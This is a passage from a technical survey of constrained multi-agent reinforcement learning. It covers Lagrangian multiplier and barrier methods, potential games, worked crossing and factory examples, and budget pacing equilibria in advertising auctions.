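The agents must start from a joint policy whose cost is strictly less than d. With one limit, a planner that controls all the agents can find such a policy by minimising the cost. Independent agents may fail to find one, because they can reach a point where no agent can lower the cost alone, although several could together.

The second assumption is a stronger form of strict feasibility. From any joint policy π' with a cost below d, there must be a policy π with

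J_c(π) + (1/2η)‖π − π'‖² ≤ d − ζ,

where the margin ζ > 0 is the same for every π'. In other words, wherever the agents are, they can get well below the limit without moving far.

This can fail in a simple game. Two agents each choose between two actions, the cost is 1 if their choices differ, and the limit is 1/2. If both choose at random with equal probability, the expected cost is exactly 1/2, and neither agent can change it alone. They can lower it together, but if they change their policies only slightly, the squared term adds more than the reduction in cost. Policies close to this point therefore have almost no margin. With a limit of 0.4 the problem disappears, because the point is no longer close to any permitted policy.

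The theorem also requires that the game can start in any state the agents might later reach. Otherwise, they might never learn about some states that matter.

Under these assumptions, one of the joint policies along the way is an ε-Nash equilibrium. If the agents know the exact gradients, this takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps. If they have to estimate the gradients from play, it takes on the order of 1/ε⁷ samples, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the game. This total comes from about 1/ε² updates, each of which needs 1/ε³ small steps, with 1/ε² episodes per step to measure the cost. With estimated gradients, the guarantee holds only in expectation. In both cases, the agents don't find out which of their joint policies is the equilibrium.

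Jordan and colleagues compare this with earlier results for potential games:

| | No limit | One shared limit |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁵ |
| Learning at the same time | 1/ε⁵ | 1/ε⁷ |

Adding a limit multiplies the bound by 1/ε² in both rows, and giving up turns does the same in both columns. The paper also cites a slightly better figure of 1/ε^4.5 for simultaneous learning without a limit. Halving ε multiplies the new bound by 128. Nobody knows whether these gaps are inherent to the problem.

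### Staying within the limit while learning

Jordan and Kamgarpour point out that this algorithm's intermediate policies may break the limit, as the drivers did at 0.35. This doesn't matter in a simulator, but it could on a real road.

Their own method adds η·log(d − cost) to every agent's reward. This term falls without bound as the cost approaches d, so it acts as a barrier. All agents receive the same term, so the game keeps a potential function. The step size shrinks with the remaining margin, so no step can cross the limit. With η = 0.01, two drivers who start at p = q = 0.2 would settle at about 0.311, where the risk is 0.097.

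Jordan and Kamgarpour proved that the method reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium in about 1/ε³ steps. They tested it on a two-player cooperative game and on a network in which five players share links of limited capacity, and the constraints held at every step. But the proof covers only one-shot games with exact gradients. It also assumes that each player's reward is concave in its own strategy, which is generally not true in Markov games, and they leave that case open.

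### Two simulations

Jordan and colleagues tested their algorithm on two problems in which coordination would be unrealistic.

The first has two, four or eight factories. In each round, every factory chooses clean production, which earns 2, or dirty production, which earns 4. If any factory chooses dirty, the next round is polluted and every factory pays a tax of 4. The tax encourages clean production, but the regulator also wants total output to meet a minimum. Each factory that chooses clean therefore adds a cost of 1, and the expected total cost is limited to 12.

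The second is an electricity market. Demand on the grid has five levels, and each small producer sells between 0 and 4 units per round. The next demand level depends on their total sales and the weather. The market's rules limit the expected total sold over the whole run to 16 units.

In both problems the potential levelled off and the cost settled around its limit. Jordan and colleagues conclude that the agents reached a constrained Nash equilibrium, with the output requirement "approximately satisfied" in the first problem and the limit met on average in the second. However, their plots show only the potential and the cost, not how much any agent could still gain by changing its policy.

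This matters because the factory game has no potential function under the paper's own definition. Suppose factory 1 switches from "always clean" to "dirty only when the air is already polluted". If factory 2 is always clean, the air is never polluted and the switch changes nothing. If factory 2 is always dirty, the switch earns factory 1 an extra 2 in every polluted round. Factory 2's gain from becoming dirty is the same whichever policy factory 1 uses. A potential function would therefore have to rise by two different amounts between the same two joint policies, depending on which factory switched first.

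The formula given for the electricity market's potential has a similar flaw. It counts the effect of the demand level once for every producer, so when one producer's policy shifts demand, the potential generally changes by a different amount than that producer's profit. The runs are therefore encouraging evidence that the method works in cases its theory doesn't cover, but they do not test the theorem.

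### Why everyone needs the same cost

The algorithm works only if all the agents switch between raising reward and lowering cost at the same moment. They do so when they share a common cost, because they all see the same value. If each agent had its own cost, one might be raising its reward while another was lowering its cost to get back within its limit. The joint step would then follow neither the potential nor any single cost.

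Jordan and colleagues discuss two ways to relax this. In the first, the agents' costs differ but have a potential function of their own, and the limit applies to that function. The agents would then need to know whether the limit holds, which they cannot determine from their own costs.

In the second, the agents have the same cost but different limits. If they can tell one another their limits, they can all adopt the strictest one. But this turns own constraints into a shared constraint. At the crossing, if driver 1 tolerates a risk of 0.1 and driver 2 tolerates 0.3, both would aim for 0.1 and might settle at p = q = 0.32. Driver 2 could then raise q to 0.9 without exceeding its own tolerance, so this is not an equilibrium under own constraints.

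Several limits on common costs need only minor changes to the method. Costs that really differ between agents remain an open problem for it.

### When each agent has its own state

Simultaneous learning is easier if the agents do not affect one another's states. *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* (Qin and Etesami, 2023) gives the example of households with solar panels and batteries. The charge in each battery depends on the household's own consumption and the local weather. The households still affect one another through the price of grid electricity, which depends on total demand.

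Even when agents have separate states, the set of occupancy measures permitted to each agent can change with the others' behavior, because Altman and colleagues allow each agent's costs to depend on what the others do. A cap on the total load on the grid would have this effect.

If an agent's cost also depends only on its own state and actions, its permitted set is fixed. A household might limit how often its battery runs flat, for example. Its permitted occupancy measures ρ_i are then those that satisfy the usual balance of visits to each state and

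Σ ρ_i(s_i, a_i) c_i(s_i, a_i) ≤ d_i.

These conditions don't involve the other households. Each agent picks a point from a fixed convex set, and its average reward is linear in its own choice, so this is an ordinary game with fewer policies to choose from. The own-constraints and shared readings are also equivalent.

Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in stationary policies remains PPAD-hard for general rewards, even if the agents know how their states evolve (Etesami, 2026, *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*).

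Etesami's algorithm is for agents that see only their own states, actions and rewards. After every step, each agent shifts its occupancy measure towards actions that gave high rewards, then adjusts the result to fit the transitions it has seen so far. Qin and Etesami's earlier method was similar, but the agents had to keep their policies fixed for long episodes and signal to one another when an episode ended.

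Etesami proved that after T steps no agent could have earned more than about 1/√T extra per step by using one fixed policy throughout. The agents' play therefore approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium also requires, roughly, that the game has a single equilibrium and that the agents' combined incentives always point towards it.

The model has rewards but no cost limits, so neither result covers constrained games. If an agent knew its own cost function, a limit on that cost would add just one linear inequality to the set it searches. An extension therefore looks plausible, but it still needs a proof. An agent could also break the limit while it is still learning how its state evolves.

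*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) studies games that combine separate states with a potential function, where agents cannot fully observe the state. Its algorithm reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in somewhat more than polynomial time. The guarantee depends on a technical quantity staying small, and the paper does not establish which kinds of games ensure this.

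### Can a penalty replace a limit?

In the games so far, an agent's value is a sum of rewards. In a convex Markov game, it can be any continuous concave function of the agent's occupancy measure. This allows objectives such as visiting all states equally often or imitating how an expert spends its time. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) studies the case of two opponents.

In *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026) also let an agent's value depend on the other agents' occupancy measures, for example when a team of robots should cover an area evenly. They proved that if no agent can gain from a small change to its policy, none can gain from a large one, so agents can search for an equilibrium in small steps. If the game has a potential function, agents that learn simultaneously find an approximate equilibrium with about 1/ε⁵ samples, or 1/ε⁴ with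 a simulator. The agents may have to share their estimated occupancy measures, since each agent's goal can depend on those of the others.

These games have no hard limits, but an agent's value can include a penalty for exceeding a limit. In Go or Wait, we could subtract (κ/2)(x − 0.1)² from the reward whenever x, the probability of Go, is above 0.1. The agent's best choice is then x = 0.1 + 1/κ. With κ = 100, it chooses Go 11% of the time.

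The same penalty also works reasonably well in the two-by-two game where a fixed Lagrange multiplier failed. With κ = 100, the game has an equilibrium close to the constrained optimum, with a cost of about 0.516 instead of 0.5. In both games, the excess equals the agent's correct multiplier divided by κ. A larger κ reduces the excess but never removes it, and Barakat and colleagues' bound on the number of steps grows with κ.

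A penalty proportional to the excess would do better in Go or Wait. If it were more than 1 per unit of excess, the agent would go exactly 10% of the time. But this penalty has a kink at the limit, and Barakat and colleagues' theorems require smooth functions. The theorems can therefore handle a limit that the agents may slightly exceed, such as an energy budget, but they do not guarantee that the agents will stay within it.

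## One Lagrange multiplier for each agent

A penalty of fixed strength can leave the agents slightly over their limits. The two-step method for a single agent avoids this by adjusting the Lagrange multiplier as it runs. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to several agents with different rewards. The agents look for a Nash equilibrium under the current multipliers, then adjust the multipliers. This avoids the problem in the two-by-two game, where the agents looked for the best joint policy instead.

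### The Lagrangian game

Suppose each agent i has a cost c_i, a limit d_i on its expected total, and its own multiplier λ_i. In the Lagrangian game, agent i receives

r_i − λ_i c_i

at each step, and there are no limits. The method works in rounds, called epochs:

1. The agents find a Nash equilibrium of the Lagrangian game at the current multipliers.
2. They play it for a fixed number of steps, and each agent measures its cost Ĉ_i.
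3. Each multiplier becomes λ_i + η(Ĉ_i − d_i), or zero if that number is negative.

A later paper, *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, gives each agent a separate multiplier. Each limit belongs to one agent, although whether the agent meets it may depend on what the others do, and each agent updates its multiplier from its own observations. This version therefore suits own constraints. The original version suits a shared constraint because its limits apply to the system as a whole. It has one multiplier per limit, and every agent is penalized through all of the multipliers.

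Earlier papers used parts of this procedure. *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) gives each agent its own multiplier, but has a referee recommend actions to the agents. In each state, the agents play a one-shot game whose payoffs are the immediate priced reward plus the value they expect from the next state onwards. *Multimodal Maximum Entropy Dynamic Games* (2022) alternates between approximately solving an unconstrained game and updating each agent's multipliers, for agents that plan continuous movements. It proves that if the procedure converges, the result is a local generalized Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by a small permitted change, but this does not guarantee that the procedure converges.

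*Locally-Aware Constrained Games on Networks* (2020) describes the structure most clearly, by splitting a constrained game into two unconstrained ones. In the first, the players choose actions while the multipliers stay fixed. In the second, they choose multipliers, and each player's correct multiplier depends on the others' actions. A solution must be a fixed point of both games. At the crossing, suppose driver 2 goes with probability q. When q is above 0.1, driver 1's correct multiplier is 1/q, because each extra unit of allowed collision risk would raise its probability of going by 1/q. When q is below 0.1, driver 1 can always go without reaching its collision risk limit, so its correct multiplier is 0.

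### Prices at the crossing

With collision risk limits of 0.1 for driver 1 and 0.3 for driver 2, the only equilibrium when each driver is bound only by its own constraint is p = 0.1, q = 1. Driver 1's correct multiplier is then 1, and driver 2's is 0 because the collision risk of 0.1 is well below its limit.

These multipliers do not determine driver 1's policy. Driver 2's multiplier is zero, so it always goes. Driver 1 is then indifferent, as in Go or Wait, so every value of p gives an equilibrium of the Lagrangian game. A solver could return p = 0.1, but it could equally return "always go", which has ten times the permitted risk.

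Jordan and Kamgarpour use a fuller test, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions. It has four parts:

- Every limit holds.
- No price is negative.
- Each price multiplied by the unused part of its limit is zero.
- No player can gain from a small change at those prices.

They proved that when each player's problem is concave, any point that approximately passes this test is an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium. With multipliers of 1 for driver 1 and 0 for driver 2, the pair p = 0.1, q = 1 passes all four parts. "Both always go" passes the last part but breaks driver 1's limit. "Driver 1 always waits, driver 2 always goes" keeps both limits but fails the third part, because driver 1 has a positive multiplier and an unused allowance of 0.1. Solving the Lagrangian game ensures only the last part, so the multiplier updates have to ensure the other three.

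Suppose both prices start at 0, the step size η is 0.1, and the measured costs are exact. If driver 1 waits whenever it is indifferent, the run begins like this:

| Rounds | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 1's price afterwards | Driver 2's price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | goes | goes | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| 13–21 | waits | goes | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 22 | goes | goes | 1.08 | 0.64 |
| 23–31 | waits | goes | 0.99 | 0.37 |
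| 32 | goes | goes | 1.08 | 0.44 |

Driver 1's multiplier follows the same cycle as in Go or Wait. Driver 2 has a looser limit, so its multiplier rises by only 0.07 after each collision and falls by 0.03 after each round without one. With one collision every ten rounds, driver 2's multiplier falls overall and reaches zero by round 50. After that, each collision raises it to 0.07, and it returns to zero three rounds later.

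The multipliers therefore settle around 1 and 0. Driver 2 always goes, and driver 1 goes once in ten rounds, which gives each the same average reward and risk as the exact equilibrium. The method finds this arrangement without telling either driver the other's limit, but someone still has to solve the Lagrangian game each round.

The early collisions take a long time to average out. After 100 rounds there have been 20 collisions, twice the permitted number, and after 1,000 rounds there have been 110. A smaller step size makes the multipliers steadier but prolongs the initial run of collisions. With η = 0.01, the drivers collide in each of the first 112 rounds before driver 1's multiplier exceeds 1.

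### What the theorem guarantees

Das and colleagues' theorem concerns the whole sequence of policies, which they call a nonstationary solution because the policies can change from one epoch to the next. Its assumptions are that the agents can find a Nash equilibrium of every Lagrangian game, strict feasibility holds, the costs are bounded, and the measured costs are correct on average.

The last assumption needs care when costs are discounted. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight, so an agent that stopped measuring after 100 steps would underestimate the discounted total of a constant cost by more than a third.

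Under these assumptions, the theorem makes two statements:

- With probability 1, the long-run average of every cost is at or below its limit.
- No agent can raise its long-run average reward by more than ηB²/2 through a permitted change, where B bounds how far the costs can be from their limits.

"With probability 1" means that every run satisfies the limits in the long run, except for a set of runs with total probability zero. The guarantee therefore does not depend on averaging safe runs with unsafe ones. Within a run, however, low-cost epochs can offset high-cost ones, and the statement does not cap the cost of any single epoch.

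The reasoning is short if we leave out the measurement noise and look at one agent with one limit. After each epoch, its multiplier is at least its old value plus η times the excess cost. Adding this up over T epochs gives

total excess ≤ (final multiplier − starting multiplier)/η.

If the multiplier stays bounded, so does the right side, and the average excess shrinks in proportion to 1/T. In the crossing game, driver 1's multiplier after round 1,000 is 1.00, so the total excess is 1.00/0.1 = 10 collisions, the difference between 110 and the permitted 100.

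Strict feasibility keeps the multiplier bounded. Suppose an agent always has a policy whose cost is at least ζ below the limit, whatever the others do, and no change of policy can alter its reward by more than R. If its multiplier is above R/ζ, a policy with cost at or above the limit cannot be a best response, because switching to the safe policy would reduce the agent's penalty by more than it could reduce its reward. A best-responding agent therefore keeps its cost below the limit, and its multiplier falls. If an agent could never get below its limit, its multiplier might keep rising forever.

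The second statement follows from the same update. Let π_i' be a policy that keeps agent i within its limit in some epoch. The current policies are an equilibrium at the current prices, so switching to π_i' cannot raise agent i's priced reward. Therefore

gain from switching ≤ λ_i(d_i − C_i),

where C_i is the current cost. The right side is positive whenever the agent pays a price but has not used up its limit. To see how large it can be on average, square the update rule:

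(new λ_i)² ≤ λ_i² + 2ηλ_i(C_i − d_i) + η²(C_i − d_i)².

Adding this up over T epochs cancels most of the squared multipliers, so the average of λ_i(d_i − C_i) is at most ηB²/2 plus a term for the initial multiplier that vanishes as T grows. At the crossing, B is 0.9 for driver 1, so η = 0.1 limits its gain to about 0.04 per round, though its actual gain is zero.

The argument also works with an approximate solver. If each agent could gain at most δ by changing its own policy under the current multipliers, the bound becomes ηB²/2 + δ.

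### Who may deviate, and how

With a separate Lagrange multiplier for each agent, the calculation uses only agent i's own limit, so it covers every change that keeps agent i within that limit. This is the own-constraints reading. In the original version, every agent is penalized for every limit, and the bound might not cover a change that breaks another agent's limit. Das and colleagues therefore define a permitted change as one that satisfies all the system's limits, which is the shared reading.

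In both versions, the proof compares the agent's policy with alternatives that stay within the limit in every epoch. The run does not have to meet this condition, since driver 1 breaks its limit every tenth round. Driver 1 therefore has more freedom in the run than in the deviations the theorem covers, which can make a large difference.

Suppose driver 2 gets no reward whether it goes or waits, and has no limit. Every q is then a best response, and the solver can return any of them. Say it alternates between q = 1 and q = 0.2 every 10,000 rounds. When q = 1, driver 1's multiplier settles near 1 and driver 1 goes about 10% of the time. When q = 0.2, the multiplier settles near 5 and driver 1 goes about 50% of the time. Driver 1's average reward is about 0.3. Given driver 2's behaviour, no policy that keeps the risk at or below 0.1 in every round does better in the long run, so the run passes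 the theorem's test.

But driver 1 could earn 0.5 by always waiting while q = 1 and always going while q = 0.2. Its risk would be 0 in half the rounds and 0.2 in the other half, averaging 0.1. This policy is safe by the theorem's standard for the run, and it earns about two thirds more.

The price method would find this better policy if driver 2 switched every ten rounds. Driver 1's price would not have time to adjust fully and would stay somewhere between 1 and 5. At such a price, driver 1 does better by going when q = 0.2 and waiting when q = 1. So the problem comes from prices that drift over long periods, which can happen when the solver changes its choice of equilibrium.

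The comparison also holds the other agents' sequence of policies fixed. In actual play, a deviation would change the costs that the others measure, which would change the later multipliers and policies. An agent that understood this might try to exploit it, and the theorem does not rule that out.

### How this fits with the duality gap

Das and colleagues acknowledge that strong duality fails in constrained Markov games, yet their Lagrange multiplier method has a guarantee. The two-by-two game shows why these are consistent. The agents share a reward of 3 if both choose action 1, 4 if both choose action 2, and 2 otherwise. They may both choose action 2 at most half the time. The dual value is 3.5, but independent policies within this limit can earn at most about 3.09.

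With multiplier λ, "both choose action 2" is worth 4 − λ. An agent that deviated alone would get 2, so this remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds 2. Suppose the solver returns this equilibrium whenever it exists. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.1, λ rises by 0.05 per round and exceeds 2 after 41 rounds. From then on, the agents alternate between the two matching choices, as they did when they chose jointly, and earn 3.5 on average at an average cost of 1/2.

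Policies that change from round to round can beat every fixed pair of independent policies because the round number coordinates the agents as a shared coin flip would. The agents choose independently within each round, but their choices are correlated over time because they switch policies together. Averages over such sequences form a convex set, unlike the outcomes of a single round. The duality gap limits what one fixed joint policy can achieve, but the theorem does not cover fixed policies. According to a remark in the paper, the policies need not converge to a stationary limit.

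The theorem's guarantee is also weaker than a solution to the joint problem, because it only rules out gains by one agent at a time. Each agent's problem has no duality gap when the others' policies are fixed. *Computing Nash Equilibria in Potential Games with Private Uncoupled Constraints* (2024) uses the same fact for static potential games in which each player's constraints depend only on its own strategy. It proves strong duality for each player separately, assuming strict feasibility and a potential function that is convex in each player's strategy (its players minimise costs). The potential function does not need to be convex in all the strategies together, as a joint argument would require.

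The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agents earn 3.5. "Both choose action 1" is an equilibrium for every value of the multiplier λ, and if the solver always returns it, λ stays at 0 and the agents earn 3. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses action 2 with probability 1/(3 − λ). If the solver returns that one, the probability is 1/3 at the start, when λ = 0. The cost is then 1/9, which is within the limit, so λ never rises and the agents earn about 2.67. All three runs satisfy the limit and are consistent with the theorem. They differ only in which equilibrium the solver returns.

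The best independent pair, in which both agents choose action 2 about 71% of the time, is an equilibrium of the third kind, with a multiplier of about 1.59. But the multiplier updates push the agents away from it unless the run starts at exactly the right multiplier. In this equilibrium, each agent chooses action 2 with the probability that makes the other indifferent between its actions, and that probability rises with the multiplier. A slightly higher multiplier therefore leads to a higher cost, which raises the multiplier further. A slightly lower one leads to a lower cost, and the multiplier falls towards zero.

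Das and colleagues demonstrate their method on a grid version of the stag hunt, a standard game in which hunters do best by catching a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. The ordinary stag hunt has two stable outcomes, so it is a natural test for a method that depends on which equilibrium the solver returns.

### The solver does the hard part

Each epoch starts by computing a Nash equilibrium of an unconstrained Markov game, which Das and colleagues note is PPAD-hard. The method therefore reduces a constrained problem to a long series of unconstrained ones that are themselves intractable in general. This is useful progress for games that already have a good solver.

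The natural candidates are potential games. If all the agents have the same cost functions and the same Lagrange multipliers, the Lagrangian game keeps a potential function, and the agents can solve it by taking turns updating their policies. They can start from any policies because the Lagrangian game has no hard constraints, whereas taking turns under hard constraints requires starting policies that satisfy them.

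A potential game can lose its potential function when each agent has its own cost and multiplier. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions and always receive zero reward, so any constant is a potential function. Agent 1 has a cost of 1 when their choices match, and agent 2 has a cost of 1 when they differ. Once both multipliers are positive, agent 1 wants to differ and agent 2 wants to match. This is matching pennies, in which agents who take turns best-responding cycle forever, so there is no potential function.

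The solver also decides who bears the burden of a shared limit. Suppose both drivers at the crossing must keep the risk at or below 0.1 and pay the same price λ for it. Below λ = 1, both always go. Above it, the Lagrangian game has three equilibria: only driver 1 goes, only driver 2 goes, or both go with probability 1/λ. The long-run result depends on which of them the solver returns:

| Solver's choice when λ is above 1 | Driver 1 goes | Driver 2 goes | Average risk |
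|---|---|---|---|
| Only driver 2 goes | 10% | 100% | 0.1 |
| The drivers alternate | 55% | 55% | 0.1 |
| Both go with probability 1/λ | 32% | 32% | 0.1 |

In the first two rows, the multiplier keeps cycling around 1, and the drivers are certain to collide once every ten rounds. In the third, it climbs slowly to about 3.16 and stays there, and the drivers settle on a stationary policy. Unlike in the two-by-two game, a higher multiplier here makes both agents more cautious, so the updates are stable. The drivers would earn far more by alternating than by randomising, and would split the reward equally, but nothing in the method leads the solver to alternate.

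The algorithm in *Robust Constrained Markov Games*, where the agents are uncertain about the environment, also depends on its inner step. It alternates between planning for the worst case and updating Lagrange multipliers. The inner planning step solves a relaxed version of the problem, and the paper guarantees an exact equilibrium only in settings where the relaxation is tight.

### From a sequence to a policy

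The theorem gives an infinite sequence of policies, but an engineer usually wants a single policy to deploy. For a single agent, averaging the occupancy measures of the sequence gives a stationary policy with the same average reward and cost. This also works in the crossing game where each driver has its own limit, but only because driver 2 never changes its policy. After averaging, driver 1 goes 10% of the time, and the result is the exact equilibrium.

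Averaging each driver's policy separately fails when both drivers alternate. Each goes in 55% of the rounds, and they collide in 10%. If each driver uses its own average policy, they go independently with probability 0.55, so the collision risk is 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30, three times the limit. The run was safe because the drivers avoided each other's turns, and separate averaging loses that timing.

One could instead draw a single round at random and install its joint policy, as Feng and colleagues do. They report that giving some rounds a higher probability works better than drawing uniformly. But changing the probabilities cannot help at the crossing with own limits, where every policy that driver 1 has used is either "always go" or "always wait".

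Installing the whole sequence keeps the average guarantee, but it also keeps the bad epochs. Driver 1 goes in one epoch out of ten, and in that epoch the risk is 1. If an epoch lasts a thousand crossings, the cars will collide a thousand times in a row and then make nine thousand crossings without a collision. Going 10% of the time at each crossing would cause the same number of collisions in the long run, but no passenger would be certain to crash. The difference may not matter for an energy budget, which can usually be balanced over a month. But a limit on collisions is meant to protect the people in the car on each trip, so it shouldn't be averaged over epochs.

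A squared penalty, like the one that stabilised the single-agent method, can remove the indifference that causes these swings. *Multimodal Maximum Entropy Dynamic Games* uses an augmented Lagrangian of this kind for each agent. If driver 2 always goes and driver 1's multiplier is 1, the penalty makes p = 0.1 driver 1's only best choice, as in Go or Wait. However, an ordinary solver for Markov games cannot handle this penalty directly, because the square of an expected cost is not a sum of rewards over time.

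Jordan and Kamgarpour's barrier method avoids separate price updates. The barrier implies a price equal to its strength η divided by the unused part of the limit. When η = 0.01, two drivers who share a risk limit of 0.1 settle at p = q ≈ 0.311. The unused risk is then about 0.0031, so the implied price is about 3.2, close to the correct multiplier of 3.16 at the even split. The price rises as the drivers approach the limit, and their policies can settle instead of switching. However, Jordan and Kamgarpour's proof does not cover Markov games.

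Another option is to keep updating the multipliers after training. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) give the multipliers to the agents' policies as an extra input, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues did for a single agent. Each agent can then store one policy that covers all multiplier values, instead of one policy for every epoch. The agents agree on the multipliers by exchanging messages, which they must keep doing while they act. The method is for agents whose actions do not affect one another's states. If the agents update the multipliers from past costs, a multiplier still rises only after those costs have occurred.

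## Advertisers with budgets: multipliers in real auctions

Advertising platforms already give each of many competing agents its own multiplier and update it while the agents act. When someone opens a web page, advertisers bid for its ad space in an automatic auction. A typical advertiser enters thousands of these auctions a day on a single budget, usually through bidding software. Each advertiser has its own budget limit, but its spending depends on what the others bid, so this is a game with own, coupled constraints.

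### Scaling down the bids

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An advertiser without a budget limit should bid what the ad is worth to it. Its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so by bidding the ad's value it wins exactly when the price is below that value.

With a budget, the advertiser can put a price λ on each dollar it spends, as in the Lagrangian game. Winning an ad of value v at price p is then worth

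v − p − λp = v − (1 + λ)p,

which is positive when p is below v/(1 + λ). By bidding v/(1 + λ), the advertiser therefore wins exactly the ads that are worth buying. This is called pacing. In an example from Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues (2017), in *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets*, an advertiser has $10 and values every ad at $5. If it bids $5, it wins the first six auctions and runs out of money. If it bids $2, which corresponds to λ = 1.5, it skips the expensive ads and wins seven.

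The right λ depends on future auctions, so the software has to learn it. In *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, Balseiro and Gur (2019) proposed adjusting the bids after every auction. In the simplest version, λ changes by η times the amount spent minus the target per auction, as in the two-step method. For example, an advertiser with $100 for 1,000 auctions has a target of $0.10. With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, it bids $0.30 for an ad worth $0.60. If the highest rival bid is $0.25, the advertiser wins and pays $0.25, which is $0.15 above the target. λ rises to 1.015, so the advertiser would bid slightly less for the same ad next time. If the rival had bid $0.35, the advertiser would have spent nothing, and λ would have fallen to 0.99.

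This is independent learning because the advertiser uses only its own values and payments. "You don't need any data about competitors," Gur says in Stanford GSB's *Where the Bidding Never Stops* (2019).

The budget holds in every run, whereas the limits in most of the earlier games hold only on average. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version of the software that never bids more than the money it has left, and stops when the money is gone. The paper also bounds how early the money can run out. For a million auctions with values up to $1, a target of $0.10 and η = 0.001, the advertiser can miss at most about the last 90,000.

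### When everyone paces

If the rivals' bids come from a fixed distribution, the advertiser's average loss per auction, compared with the best it could have done in hindsight, shrinks towards zero. But the rivals are usually adjusting their own multipliers too. Conitzer and colleagues point out that if one bidder lowers its bids, a rival may win more ads and spend more, or win the same ads at lower prices and spend less.

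Balseiro and Gur proved that the multipliers converge if all bidders use their method and spending satisfies a condition that *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) calls strong monotonicity. Roughly, whenever the multipliers change, the spending of bidders whose multipliers rose must on balance fall relative to that of bidders whose multipliers fell. Balseiro and Gur also identified conditions under which a bidder's gain from switching to any other strategy becomes negligible as the numbers of auctions and competitors grow.

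### Pacing equilibria

Conitzer and colleagues studied where such a process could settle, in a one-shot game in which all the ads are known in advance. A pacing equilibrium consists of a multiplier for each bidder and a division of any ads on which the highest bids tie. It must satisfy two conditions:

- No bidder exceeds its budget.
- Any bidder with money left over has λ = 0, so it bids its full value.

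In a second-price auction, these conditions ensure that each multiplier is a best response to the others. Conitzer and colleagues proved that every such game has a pacing equilibrium. They first smoothed the game by letting bidders with nearly equal bids share an ad, because payoffs otherwise jump when one bid overtakes another. A theorem going back to Debreu's 1952 work guarantees that each smoothed game has an equilibrium, and these equilibria approach a pacing equilibrium as the smoothing shrinks.

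There can be several equilibria, as one of their examples shows. Three bidders compete for four ads:

| | Ad 1 | Ad 2 | Ad 3 | Ad 4 | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder A | 100 | 1 | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| Bidder B | 1 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Bidder C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In one equilibrium, A bids its full values and B bids 1% of its values (λ = 99). A wins ad 1 for 0.01 and ad 3 for 0.99, B wins ad 2 for 1, and C wins ad 4 for 100, which is A's bid. The platform earns 102. In the other equilibrium, B bids its full values and A bids 1% of its values. A then bids only 1 for ad 4, so C wins it for 1 and the platform earns 3. Either A or B can be the one that yields, as in the crossing example, but here each agent has its own constraint instead of a shared limit.

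Finding the equilibrium with the highest revenue is NP-hard. However, Conitzer and colleagues found that multiple equilibria were very rare in randomly generated games.

Whether a pacing equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium depends on what happens when one bidder pushes another over its budget. In the first equilibrium, B could raise its bids from 1% to 1.1% of its values. B would still pay 1 for ad 2, but A's payment would rise to 1.1, which is over its budget. B can make this change if it only has to meet its own budget, but not under a shared constraint, which would also require it to keep A within budget. B gains nothing if A is allowed to overspend. But if the platform drops bidders that run out of money, as real platforms do, B may profit from using up A's budget.

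Having bidders best-respond in turn does not reliably find an equilibrium either. In another of their examples, with three bidders and six ads, the multipliers return to their starting values after five rounds, although an equilibrium exists.

### Hard to compute with second prices

Chen, Kroer and Kumar (2021), in *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions*, proved that finding a pacing equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even approximately. When one bidder values an ad so highly that it always wins, it pays the runner-up's bid, so the runner-up's multiplier determines the winner's cost. With enough ads of this kind, payments can reproduce the expected payoffs of any two-player game, and a Nash equilibrium of that game can then be computed from a pacing equilibrium.

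So unless every problem in PPAD is easy, no pacing method, including Balseiro and Gur's, can converge quickly in all markets. Their convergence theorem is consistent with the hardness result because it covers only markets in which bidders' values are largely independent and vary continuously.

Hard cases may be unusual in practice. In simulations based on real auctions, Conitzer and colleagues found that adaptive pacing came close to a computed equilibrium, and that starting it from the equilibrium multipliers improved the results. Shimizu (2026) notes in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* that fast algorithms also exist when the number of bidders or different goods is fixed.

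### Easy to compute with first prices

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets* (2018) shows that the pacing equilibria are then the solutions of a convex program, which computers can solve efficiently. Let v_ij be the value of ad j to bidder i, x_ij the share of the ad it gets, B_i its budget and w_i its leftover money. The program is to

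maximise Σ_i (B_i log u_i − w_i)

subject to

u_i ≤ Σ_j v_ij x_ij + w_i, Σ_i x_ij ≤ 1, and no negative shares or leftovers.

Let α_i = B_i/u_i be the fraction of its value that bidder i bids, which is 1/(1 + λ_i) in the earlier notation. At the optimum, each ad goes to the bidder with the highest bid, α_i v_ij. The Lagrange multiplier on the ad's supply equals that bid, so it is the ad's price. No α_i exceeds 1, and α_i equals 1 if bidder i has money left. Bidder i pays a total of α_i(u_i − w_i) = B_i − w_i, which is within its budget. The optimum is therefore a pacing equilibrium. The objective is concave and the constraints are linear, so there is no duality gap, unlike in the joint problem for the two-by-two game.

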